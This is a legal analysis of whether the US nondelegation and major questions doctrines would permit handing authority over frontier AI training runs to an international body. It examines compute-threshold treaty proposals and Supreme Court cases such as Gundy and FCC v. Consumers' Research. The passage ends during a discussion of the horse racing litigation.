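# Nondelegation, major questions and the transfer of US authority over AI to an international body

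## What would the United States be handing over, and by what legal act?

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving its legislative power to someone else. The major questions doctrine requires the executive branch to have clear authorization from Congress before it can claim a power of vast economic or political significance. Courts developed both doctrines mainly in disputes over federal agencies. Courts would face a less familiar problem if the United States agreed to let an international body decide which frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) a company may train or release.

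No body of that kind exists yet, though researchers have proposed some. Whether the nondelegation or major questions doctrine would prevent the transfer depends a good deal on what the body may decide and on whether its decisions apply to companies or only to governments.

### How a rule comes to bind people in the United States

A bill normally becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the President signs it. Statutes that regulate an industry usually leave much of the detail to a federal agency, which writes regulations, issues licenses and pursues violators. The agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. Under a purely domestic scheme for AI, Congress would require a license for large training runs, and an agency would grant or refuse the licenses.

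Promises to other countries follow separate rules. Stephen Mulligan, an attorney at the research service that advises Congress, sorts them into treaties, executive agreements and non-binding instruments (Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*). In US usage, a treaty is an agreement that the President ratifies after two thirds of the Senate consent, so if all hundred senators vote, thirty-four can block one. (International lawyers use the word for any binding agreement between states, which causes confusion.) An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the President makes it without the two-thirds vote. Some executive agreements rest on a statute that both houses passed by ordinary majorities, and others rest on the President's own authority. A non-binding instrument creates no legal duty, though breaking it may have political consequences.

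Presidents have used all of these for important matters. The Senate approved the New START arms control treaty. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, which is binding under international law, without specific approval from Congress. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was non-binding. Mulligan notes that most US commitments never go to the Senate as treaties.

A commitment can bind the United States toward other countries without binding anyone inside it. This is true of a treaty provision that is not self-executing, which judges cannot enforce until Congress passes a statute to implement it. US courts enforce a self-executing treaty without a further act of Congress, and such a treaty ranks with federal statutes, above state law and below the Constitution.

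Suppose a treaty lets an international body stop AI training runs, and the body orders a developer in California to stop one. If the treaty is not self-executing and Congress has passed nothing, the developer can continue the run. The United States would be in breach of the treaty, and its treaty partners could protest or retaliate. But the order would not be "binding in domestic law", that is, enforceable in US courts against people and companies, so no US court would fine the developer for ignoring it.

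A working AI body would probably need two legal acts: an international agreement that creates it and a statute that gives its decisions force in US law. A self-executing treaty could in principle do both. Congress could also act by statute alone, by making it illegal to train a model above whatever limit a named foreign body currently publishes. This last method is automatic adoption, in which another body's future decisions become US law without a new decision by a US authority.

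### Four degrees of authority

"International body" can mean a panel of scientists or a regulator with the power to shut down a data center. Only some of these bodies need an international delegation, which is a grant of authority to make decisions that bind the United States or people in it. There are four degrees of authority to distinguish.

- Advice: the body studies the technology, publishes reports and recommends. Governments and companies may ignore it.
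- Fact-finding: inspectors visit data centers, count chips, read logs and report what they find. They do not decide what the rules allow. They do need a legal right to enter private property, and somebody has to give them one.
- Standard-setting: the body writes a technical rule, and US law takes the rule over.
- Direct orders: the body deals with a US developer by name, permits or refuses a training run, or tells the developer to stop, and US law makes the developer obey.

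How much authority standard-setting hands over depends on how US law adopts the standard. If Congress copies an existing international limit into a statute, Congress has chosen the limit, and the international body has done little more than advise. If a federal agency reviews each revision and decides whether to adopt it, the choice still belongs to a US authority. If a statute adopts future revisions automatically, no US authority decides on them after Congress's initial vote.

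The degrees overlap in practice. If a statute requires an automatic shutdown when an inspector finds that a company exceeded a limit, the finding works much like an order. A technical definition, such as one that counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total computation, can tighten a limit as effectively as lowering the number would.

### What people have proposed

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. Under its article-by-article draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the single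 arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. For further training of an existing model, the prohibition starts at 10^23.

These limits are strict. The prohibition would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to sit in a monitored facility. At the rated speed that Scher and colleagues give for the H100, a cluster of exactly 16 would need about two years of continuous work to reach 10^24 operations. The limit is presumably meant to ensure that anyone cheating with unmonitored hardware would be very slow.

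Two organs would run the scheme. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and takes positive decisions only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints, does the daily work, and each Council member can veto its decisions. Among them the two organs and their inspectors would hold powers of several degrees:

| Power in the draft | Degree |
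|---|---|
| Receiving training code, data and computation estimates before a run | Fact-finding |
| Changing the computation thresholds | Standard-setting |
| Keeping the list of AI techniques that larger runs may use | Standard-setting |
| Approving or refusing a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Direct orders |
| Ordering a pause when monitoring turns up worrying capabilities | Direct orders |

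The United States would hand over more than its vetoes suggest. China could not outvote it on the Council, but inspectors representing each country must approve, in writing and on site, any training run between the two thresholds before it starts. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company's run on American soil. The US veto applies to decisions of the Technical Body and might not cover an inspector's refusal. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States also could not raise the ceiling without China's agreement. In urgent cases the Director-General may change the thresholds immediately, and the change can last thirty days without the Council's approval.

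The draft places its main duties on governments. Each party promises to ban training runs above the limits and not to permit them within its jurisdiction, which reads like a promise to legislate. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty is a useful precedent for numerical caps but less so for delegation, because the two governments set the cap themselves, whereas an international body could later change the AI limits. The treaty also limited the governments' own weapons tests, while private companies carry out most frontier training, so an AI cap has to work inside domestic law in a way that the test ban did not.

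Other proposals would require much less authority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is about checking where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether the results of model evaluations are authentic, all of which is fact-finding. The paper mentions a more ambitious arrangement, in which a developer would need international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe. Such approval would be a license, and so a direct order. The paper uses computation thresholds instead, on the ground that the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to say much about safety cases.

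*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes the institute's draft as its model but addresses a harder problem, how to verify a ban on research that would make AI more capable or help people evade the checks. Its verification authority might be a technical body with staff from certain signatory countries, whose inspectors monitor and report. This too is fact-finding, but the paper takes no position on where prohibited research begins. Someone has to draw that boundary, and doing so means setting a standard. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General could redraw it for thirty days in urgent cases.

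Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI brought a looser request to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Amodei asked countries to work out how to verify what models can do and to establish common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse, and Altman joined the call for international safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the United Kingdom would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Companies could follow common standards voluntarily without any delegation, but a US statute that made each new version compulsory would require one. The request could therefore fall anywhere from advice to standard-setting with automatic adoption.

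Scher and colleagues list a joint global effort to develop AI among the alternatives others have proposed for avoiding a race. A laboratory that governments fund and run together needs no authority over private developers, at least at first. If its members later decided to bar anyone else from competing with it, somebody would need to issue orders to that effect.

### Where US policy stood in late 2026

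The Trump administration opposes an international AI regulator. In September President Trump called international control of AI a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026), and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify a new global governance structure. On November 19 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", a narrower objection that would leave room for a domestic regulator. "Robust" is probably correct, because IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC,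 acknowledges risks* (2026) took it from the White House press pool, but Trump's September remark shows his opposition to an international body either way. In Congress, Sanders and Casar have proposed strict regulation. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced development until new rules exist, and create a cabinet-level federal agency to enforce them, with prison terms of up to 20 years. It would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements, but the summary names no international body and gives none any power. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

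The closest thing to a negotiation is a set of talks between the United States and China. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments. The announced terms set no limits on training and create no institution that could set them. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that within a week Trump rejected such calls and instead announced a voluntary accord with six US technology companies. An exchange of views is at most advice, and neither doctrine applies to it.

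### The example agency

The example agency is hypothetical. To test the doctrines, it is given more power than any body under consideration in Washington and a simpler design than the one in the institute's draft. Its members are governments with one vote each, and they decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States is a member without a veto. If thirty countries join, twenty votes carry a decision, so the United States would need ten allies to block one.

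The agency sets a ceiling on the computation that may go into a training run, licenses runs above the ceiling, and can order a run stopped.

The ceiling starts at 10^27 operations, a thousand times the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training. A developer who stays below the ceiling needs no license. A hundred thousand H100 chips running at their rated speed would take about four months to perform 10^27 operations, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at full speed.

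Setting the ceiling is standard-setting. For the ceiling to work in the United States, a statute or a self-executing treaty would have to forbid unlicensed runs above whatever number the agency has in force, which is automatic adoption. Granting a license, refusing one and stopping a run are all direct orders. The agency would also depend on fact-finding, because someone has to count the operations in each run, though national inspectors could do that on its behalf.

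The United States would be handing over the power to change the 10^27 ceiling. The initial figure is not itself a transfer, because Congress would know it when it voted and could have written it into a statute itself. But suppose the body's members voted a year later, over US objections, to cut the ceiling to 10^25. Developers who had planned runs between the two figures would then need permission from abroad because of a decision that no American official made.

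Licensing also hands over the decision about whether a particular company may build a particular model. A company that was denied a license would have good reason to challenge the denial in a US court. It might start its training run anyway, wait for the Justice Department to sue under the implementing statute, and argue in its defense that Congress had no power to let foreign governments make that decision. If the President had put the scheme into effect under an older statute, without a new vote in Congress, the company could also argue that the older statute did not clearly authorize the scheme.

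## How much power may Congress delegate?

Part of a developer's case against the example agency would be that Congress gave away too much power, or gave too little guidance on using it. That objection could be made whoever received the power, so it can be tested on an ordinary federal agency with the same powers over training runs. As the law stood in late 2026, Congress could grant that agency all of these powers, and the statute would not have to be very precise.

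### The intelligible principle test

Article I of the Constitution vests all the legislative powers it grants in Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not delegate them. But nobody can carry out a law without making some choices it leaves open, so a ban on all discretion would be unworkable. The Court therefore needed a way to tell ordinary discretion from a forbidden transfer of legislative power.

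The Supreme Court settled on a test in 1928, in *J.W. Hampton v. United States*, a dispute over the tariff on barium dioxide. Congress had set the duty at four cents a pound but let the President raise or lower it by up to half, to between two and six cents, if the change would equalize production costs in the United States and competing countries. An importer objected that Congress could not share its power over customs duties. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a delegation is lawful if Congress lays down an "intelligible principle" that the recipient must follow, and that equalizing costs was such a principle.

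The fullest recent statement of the test is in the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. Judges also consider whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. It can say little or nothing about how an agency should define a "country elevator" (a kind of grain store), but it must say more when the agency's rules will affect the entire economy.

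The Court has found an intelligible principle missing only twice, both times in 1935 and in provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute. The provision in *Panama Refining v. Ryan* let the President ban the shipment of certain oil, but Congress had not said when or why he should do so. He therefore had no policy to carry out, and the courts had no standard for reviewing his decisions. The provision in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* gave him far more power, letting him approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade in the country. Congress stated some aims, which were to rehabilitate, correct and expand the economy, but they were so general that hardly any code would have fallen outside them.

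No federal statute has failed the test since, although several were very loosely worded. The Court has upheld powers to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to fix air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". The Justices read each phrase together with the rest of its statute, so that "public interest" in a regulatory law came to mean the purposes of that law, not anything that might be good for the public. This approach usually gives even a vague phrase some limits, which is enough to pass the test. Courts have also seldom felt qualified to overrule Congress on how much policy judgment it may leave to officials. As Antonin Scalia wrote in a 1989 dissent, everyone has to concede that officials who execute a law will make some policy judgments, so the argument is only about how much is too much.

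### The challenge in *Gundy*

The intelligible principle test nearly lost its majority on the Supreme Court in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The case concerned a 2006 statute that requires sex offenders to register in every state where they live, work or study, and punishes failure to register with up to ten years in prison. Congress wrote detailed instructions for future offenders. For the roughly half a million people already convicted, it said only that the Attorney General could "specify the applicability" of the requirements and write rules for their registration.

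Herman Gundy was one of these people. He had pleaded guilty in Maryland in 2005 to sexually assaulting a minor, moved to New York after his release, and never registered there. After a federal court convicted him of failing to register, he argued that Congress had let the Attorney General decide, for any reason or none, whether people like him had to.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four Justices, thought that the Attorney General had no such choice. In an earlier case, the Court had already read the provision as a way to deal with practical problems. For instance, the statute told offenders to register before they left prison, but many of the earlier offenders had left long ago. Congress had also announced a "comprehensive" system and defined a sex offender as someone who "was convicted" of an offense, and its members had worried in debate about some 100,000 offenders missing from existing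 registers. Kagan concluded that the Attorney General had to register the earlier offenders as soon as feasible and could only delay their registration. She easily upheld such a limited power, writing that if it were unconstitutional, "then most of Government is unconstitutional". She accepted that an unlimited power to exempt people would have raised a nondelegation question.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, thought Congress had been unable to agree on what to do and had passed the problem to the Attorney General. The Justice Department had told the Court in the earlier case that the statute did not require the Attorney General to act at all. Kagan's reading was generous to Congress, as the words "as soon as feasible" appear nowhere in the provision. But judges who can supply a limit by interpretation rarely need to strike a statute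 down, which largely explains why the doctrine has been dormant since 1935.

Gorsuch wanted to return to what he took to be the founders' rule. He defined legislative power as the power to make general rules for the future conduct of private people. In his view, the founders made this power hard to use by requiring both houses and usually the President to agree. They wanted laws to be few, to protect minorities, and to come from people voters could hold responsible. He thought Congress could still give others three kinds of task.

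- Filling in details: once Congress has made the policy decision about private conduct, another branch may supply what is missing. In 1825 the Court let federal courts adjust the state procedures that Congress had told them to follow. Later it let officials design tax stamps for margarine packages and, with much larger consequences, write rules to protect public forests.
- Finding facts: Congress may make a rule and let its application depend on something that the executive has to establish. During the Napoleonic Wars, Congress provided for an embargo against Britain or France if the President found that the other country had stopped interfering with American trade. It also let the Brooklyn Bridge go ahead if the Secretary of War found that the bridge would not obstruct shipping.
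- Matters that overlap another branch's own powers: Congress may leave the President wide discretion over things that already fall within executive power, which includes much of foreign affairs.

That made four votes against three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part because he had joined the Court after the argument. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold Gundy's conviction, in an opinion of a few paragraphs. He agreed that the provision satisfied the existing test. But he wrote that he would support reconsidering "the approach we have taken for the past 84 years" if a majority were willing, and that without a majority it would be "freakish" to single out this provision.

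### Telephone subsidies and the missing number

The next big test concerned a charge on telephone bills. Under the Communications Act, as amended in 1996, telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, low-income people, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payments every quarter. It divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue, and each carrier owes that fraction of its own revenue. In the first quarter of 2022 the fraction was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting revenue of $100 million had to pay $25.2 million, which it could recover from its customers.

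Congress never set a rate or a maximum for these payments. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, and others challenged the scheme. A federal appeals court held it unconstitutional, partly because a private company helps the FCC with its projections.

The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Kagan, this time writing for a majority, found that the statute set both a general policy and boundaries. Congress had told the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" to support the subsidy programs. The challengers read this as only a minimum, but Kagan read it as a maximum too. She reasoned that a friend who orders 500 pizzas for five people has not bought a sufficient amount of food.

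Such a limit is only as strict as the limits on the programs the money must pay for. On Kagan's reading, the FCC may subsidize a service only if it is essential to education, health or safety, if a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it, and if it can be affordable. The money may go only to groups Congress named. The challengers objected that Congress had called universal service an "evolving level" of service, which seemed to let the FCC redefine it at will. Kagan answered that the services may change with technology while the criteria stay the same. This part of the opinion would be useful to anyone defending an AI statute, because an AI regulator would face much faster change than the telephone industry did.

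The challengers mainly argued that a law that raises money must include a number, such as a tax rate or a cap on the total. The Court had refused to make a special rule for taxes in *J.W. Hampton* and again in 1989, and Kagan followed those decisions. She also noted that the rule would apply to other statutes, because the Federal Reserve Board and the agencies that charter and insure banks all collect money under provisions that contain no number.

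Kagan also doubted that requiring a numerical cap would achieve much. A standard expressed in words can be a tighter limit than a number. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, for example, would satisfy the challengers but leave the agency with practically unlimited power.

Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that the scheme failed even the modern version of the test, and he did not press his theory from *Gundy* because the challengers had said that the Court need not revisit the test. He reasoned that Congress has to confine taxation more closely than lesser powers because it is one of the greatest powers of government. He said the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate, with a possible exception where Congress had capped the total. He saw some value in even an absurdly high cap, because a member of Congress who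 voted for a $5 trillion telephone tax would have to explain the vote to constituents.

Gorsuch also accused the majority of rewriting the statute to save it. Congress told the FCC to "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used, and the FCC itself had maintained for years that a service need not meet every criterion. Gorsuch has a point about the word "consider." It is harder to say whether the limits worked in practice, because the two opinions measure growth from different years. Gorsuch counted from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled by 2024 after adjusting for inflation. Kagan counted from 1999, when all of the programs were running, and found that the money raised rose from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her starting point seems fairer for judging how the FCC used its discretion, since a program in its first months will grow in any case.

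The majority did not rule on two other provisions, which let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services, mainly for schools, libraries and health care providers, without applying the usual criteria. Kagan explained that the challengers had made no specific argument about them. Gorsuch saw this as a sign that some delegations are too loose even for the majority. That may be optimistic, but the Court did not give Congress unlimited power to delegate. Kagan agreed that a power to raise $5 trillion at the FCC's sole discretion would pose a constitutional problem.

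### Why the revival did not come

Observers had expected a different result. On the day of the *Gundy* decision, SCOTUSblog wrote that the case mattered because of what the dissent and Alito's opinion might lead to. Four Justices had shown interest in a stricter rule. Kavanaugh later wrote that Gorsuch's dissent might deserve further consideration, and in 2020 Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the four Justices in Kagan's plurality. By the time the telephone case reached the Court, experts said a majority of the Justices had expressed interest in new limits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court to weigh congressional power to delegate* (2025).

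Only three justices voted for a stricter rule. Roberts, who had joined the dissent in *Gundy*, now joined Kagan's opinion, as did Kavanaugh, Barrett, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Support for a stricter rule had fallen from four justices to three while the Court as a whole had become more conservative.

Roberts and Barrett did not explain their votes, so their reasons are partly guesswork. The case was a poor one for changing the law because the challengers were willing to argue under the existing test, the major carriers' trade associations defended the charge, and a ruling against it would have put the funding of several bank regulators in doubt. Kavanaugh, who wrote separately, thought that other doctrines, including the major questions doctrine, had already dealt with much of the concern about broad delegations.

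Gorsuch answered that the major questions doctrine is a way of reading statutes, so it offers no protection when Congress gives its power away "clearly and unmistakably". Congress would presumably delegate power clearly in a statute written to set up an AI licensing agency, which would leave the nondelegation doctrine as the main objection.

The same nine Justices sit today. *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* (Stanton, 2026) reported after the November elections that President Trump had appointed no one to the Court in his second term and that neither Alito nor Thomas had retired. Democrats won a Senate majority in those elections and could block a nominee for the next two years. Alito has been weighing retirement (Roll Call, *Replacing Alito on the court?*, 2026) but is staying for the current term (ABC News, *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court*, 2026). If he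 left and the Senate kept his seat empty, the stricter rule would have two supporters among eight Justices.

The Court also has no obvious case in which it might change course. In June 2026 it declined to hear a nondelegation challenge to limits on refrigerants, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Supreme Court gears up for new term with major cases* (2026) lists climate change, immigration and gun rights among the most prominent disputes of the term that began in October. The Court is also considering whether the Labor Department may use in-house courts to penalize employers of temporary farm workers, a case that Law360's *Up Next At High Court* placed in the November sitting. That case is about agency power, but Bloomberg Law's *Justices to Review DOL Agency Judges' Power Over Work Visas* (2026) explained that the Justices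 agreed to decide whether the department may judge violations itself. A less prominent case could still include a nondelegation claim.

### Did the founders have such a rule?

Gorsuch's theory depends on founding-era history that historians dispute. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley deny that the founders had a nondelegation rule. Gorsuch relies on John Locke's statement that a legislature may not "transfer the power of making laws to any other hands". Mortenson and Bagley think Locke and his readers were worried about a legislature giving its power away permanently, and saw nothing wrong with a transfer it could take back at any time.

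The first Congresses left a lot to the discretion of the executive branch. A 1790 statute let three officials grant patents for inventions they thought "sufficiently useful and important". Another 1790 statute required a license to trade with Indian tribes and made traders follow whatever rules the President prescribed.

*Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), by Ilan Wurman, is probably the best reply. One of its main pieces of evidence is a 1791 House debate over whether to let the President choose mail routes. James Madison and others objected that the Constitution gave this choice to Congress, and the House rejected the proposal. So at least some of the founders believed in a limit on delegation. It is less clear that they agreed on where the limit lay, because the postal law Congress passed a few months later still gave the Postmaster General some discretion over the routes.

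Gorsuch answers that patents, military pensions and post roads were never traditionally legislative matters, so the early statutes delegating power over them prove little about delegating power over private conduct. The law on Indian trade is harder for him to explain because it set up a licensing scheme for private businesses with almost no standards, although one could treat dealings with the tribes as part of foreign affairs.

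None of this currently decides cases, because Kagan's majority relied on the Court's precedents. It would matter a great deal if five Justices wanted to replace the test.

### Two mandates for an AI agency

If Congress created a federal AI agency and told it only to "regulate AI in the public interest", the mandate would look much like the one in *Schechter Poultry*. The Court has upheld "the public interest" as a standard before, but in statutes whose other provisions gave the phrase content. This statute would have almost no other provisions to do that. Kagan and Gorsuch agree that a broad power needs more guidance than a narrow one, and this power would be very broad because so many trades now use AI.

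A court applying Kagan's test would probably try to uphold the mandate by reading it narrowly. If the statute opened with a declaration about catastrophic accidents, for example, judges could read "public interest" to mean preventing such accidents. The agency would then have less power than the words suggest, and could not refuse a license because a model might put translators out of work. If Congress supplied no such declaration and no useful legislative history, the mandate could well become the third delegation to fail, although it is hard to be very confident of that because none has failed in ninety years.

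Under Gorsuch's approach the mandate fails. Congress would have made no policy decision for the agency to complete and named no fact for it to find. The President also may not license private companies at home without a statute. A familiar phrase such as "just and reasonable" would not help, because Gorsuch insists that such words have a settled meaning only in fields with a long history, like the regulation of utility prices, and AI has no such history.

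A more careful Congress might write something like this instead:

- The agency's purpose is to prevent AI systems from causing, or helping someone to cause, a thousand or more deaths in a single incident.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 operations without a license. The agency may move this ceiling to anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28, but only after finding that the current figure misses systems capable of the harm or covers systems that are not.
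- The agency must grant a license unless it finds, in writing and on the evidence of tests, that the finished system would probably be capable of the harm.
- The agency may order a run stopped only if tests find one of the dangerous capabilities that the statute lists.

This delegation passes Kagan's test comfortably. The policy is to prevent a particular harm, the required findings set the boundaries of the agency's power, and a court could check whether the agency had made those findings. The Supreme Court has upheld an air pollution law that gave less guidance.

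Under Kagan's test, a numerical ceiling matters less than a principle to guide the agency. Her $5 trillion example applies to AI as well. If Congress fixed the ceiling at 10^27 and let the agency grant or refuse licenses as it pleased, the statute would contain a number but no principle for licensing. The range from 10^26 to 10^28 is also probably unnecessary under her test. Congress could let the agency cut the ceiling to 10^25, as in the earlier example, provided that only the stated harm could justify the cut.

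The range matters much more to Gorsuch. He defended the 1928 tariff decision because the President could change the duty only within numerical bounds, and only after finding specific facts. The AI ceiling has both features, but its range is far wider. The President could change the duty by up to half, whereas the agency could change the ceiling by up to a factor of ten in either direction. A judge who shared Gorsuch's views might accept that as filling in a technical detail, or might think that the agency was in effect deciding whom to regulate.

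Licensing is even harder to defend. Gorsuch would let an agency find facts, but a finding about a model that does not exist yet is a forecast. The Secretary of War's finding about the Brooklyn Bridge was also a forecast, so that alone cannot make licensing unconstitutional. But engineers could predict fairly well whether ships would fit under a bridge. It is much harder to predict from a training plan what a model will be able to do, and where the evidence runs out, an official has to make a policy decision about how much risk is acceptable. The word "probably" in the statute helps because it means that Congress has chosen the level of risk. If Congress had written "unreasonable risk" instead, the agency would be choosing it. Stop orders are the easiest of the three powers to defend, since testers can measure what a partly trained model already does.

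A statute that satisfied Gorsuch would be harder to keep up to date. If developers learned to build equally dangerous systems with 10^25 operations, the agency could not lower the ceiling far enough to cover them until Congress voted again.

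## May the recipient be a body outside the federal government?

The more careful of the two AI statutes would probably be lawful if a federal agency administered it. If Congress gave the powers to the example agency instead and changed nothing else, the policy and the boundaries would be the same, so the statute would still contain an intelligible principle. But the Supreme Court developed that test in cases about presidents and federal agencies, and it has never decided whether a stricter rule applies when the power goes to an international body.

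The Court has said more about private companies and trade groups. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to private parties unless a public authority keeps the power to decide. An international agency is not a private company, but a developer challenging such an agency would probably start with the private nondelegation cases, because they show the Court's concerns about giving power to bodies outside the government.

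### Coal producers who made rules for their rivals

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilize the coal industry by letting most of the industry set rules for the rest. If the producers of more than two thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of more than half the miners agreed on maximum working hours, the limit applied to every producer who had joined a federal coal code. A heavy tax pushed producers to join. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that Congress had given power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they were regulating.

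The Court contrasted the coal producers with an official body, which it presumed to be disinterested. The producers were outside the government and were also making rules for their own competitors, and it is not entirely clear which of these facts led the Court to reject the scheme. The example agency is also outside the federal government, but its members are governments, most of which do not sell AI models. A developer might answer that some of these governments have national companies to protect, and that a country whose companies are behind would gain from stopping an American training run.

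Congress tried again with a new scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices. Lower courts have treated *Adkins* as the model ever since, allowing private parties to draft a rule if a public official can reject it or write a different one.

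### When is a company part of the government?

Litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, tested which bodies count as private. Amtrak runs many of its trains on track that freight railroads own. A 2008 statute required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together, and freight railroads that delayed passenger trains could face an investigation. An arbitrator could settle disagreements between Amtrak and the agency. The freight railroads argued that a private company was helping to regulate them, and in 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed.

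The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2015 and sent the case back. It held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose because the government controlled it, even though the statute that set up Amtrak says it is not a federal agency. The federal government had created Amtrak, owned most of its stock, chose most of its board and paid it large subsidies. The freight railroads then won on other grounds, including that Amtrak had a commercial interest in the rules. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit saved the rest of the scheme by removing the arbitrator, so that no standard could take effect without the federal agency's agreement.

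The example agency would do badly on the Amtrak test because the United States would be one of thirty founders and would choose one of thirty voting members. The agency would be public in the ordinary sense, but not part of the US government.

### A private administrator with the FCC in charge

The telephone subsidy case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, also raised a private nondelegation issue. A private nonprofit administers the fund and helps the FCC with its projections, and the challengers said that it was in effect setting the charge.

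The Supreme Court disagreed, because the FCC had the final say throughout. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and makes it follow FCC rules. It reviews the company's figures, revises them if necessary and publishes the resulting rate. It then has 14 days to make changes, after which the rate counts as approved. The 14-day rule suggests that an official in an AI scheme need not sign every decision. It is weaker support for approval by silence alone, because the FCC had already reviewed the figures before the 14 days began.

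The Court also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that a broad grant of authority to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company could be unconstitutional together even if each was lawful alone. It answered that the ordinary nondelegation doctrine stops an agency from legislating, while the private nondelegation doctrine stops people outside government from governing. Because the doctrines guard against different things, a scheme that comes close to violating both is still lawful if it violates neither.

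An AI statute therefore has to pass two separate tests, and clear instructions from Congress would not make up for an unlawful recipient. The Court's description of the private nondelegation doctrine refers to nongovernmental bodies, so read literally, it might not cover an agency made up of governments. It could also be read to cover anyone outside the federal government.

### Horse racing and the limits of oversight

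The most active current dispute is about horse racing. In 2020 Congress recognized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Four members of its board come from the industry and five from outside. The Authority sends its proposed rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which originally had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views.

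The Fifth Circuit struck the scheme down in 2022, and Congress quickly amended the statute to let the FTC repeal, add to or change the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking provisions have upheld them, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan explained for the Fifth Circuit that the problem with the original scheme was that the FTC could not overrule the Authority's policy choices, not that a private body proposed the rules. The challengers objected that people might have to obey a bad rule while the FTC worked on replacing it, but Duncan thought the FTC could address that by, for example, delaying when new rules take effect.

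The courts disagree about whether the FTC has enough control over the Authority's enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and ask a court for an injunction without the FTC's prior permission. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards and decide the matter afresh. The Sixth Circuit considers that enough, particularly because the FTC also controls the rules under which the Authority investigates. The Fifth Circuit held in June 2026 that it is not enough, concluding that an entity with such powers "does not operate under that agency's 'authority and surveillance'", as quoted in Daily Racing Form.

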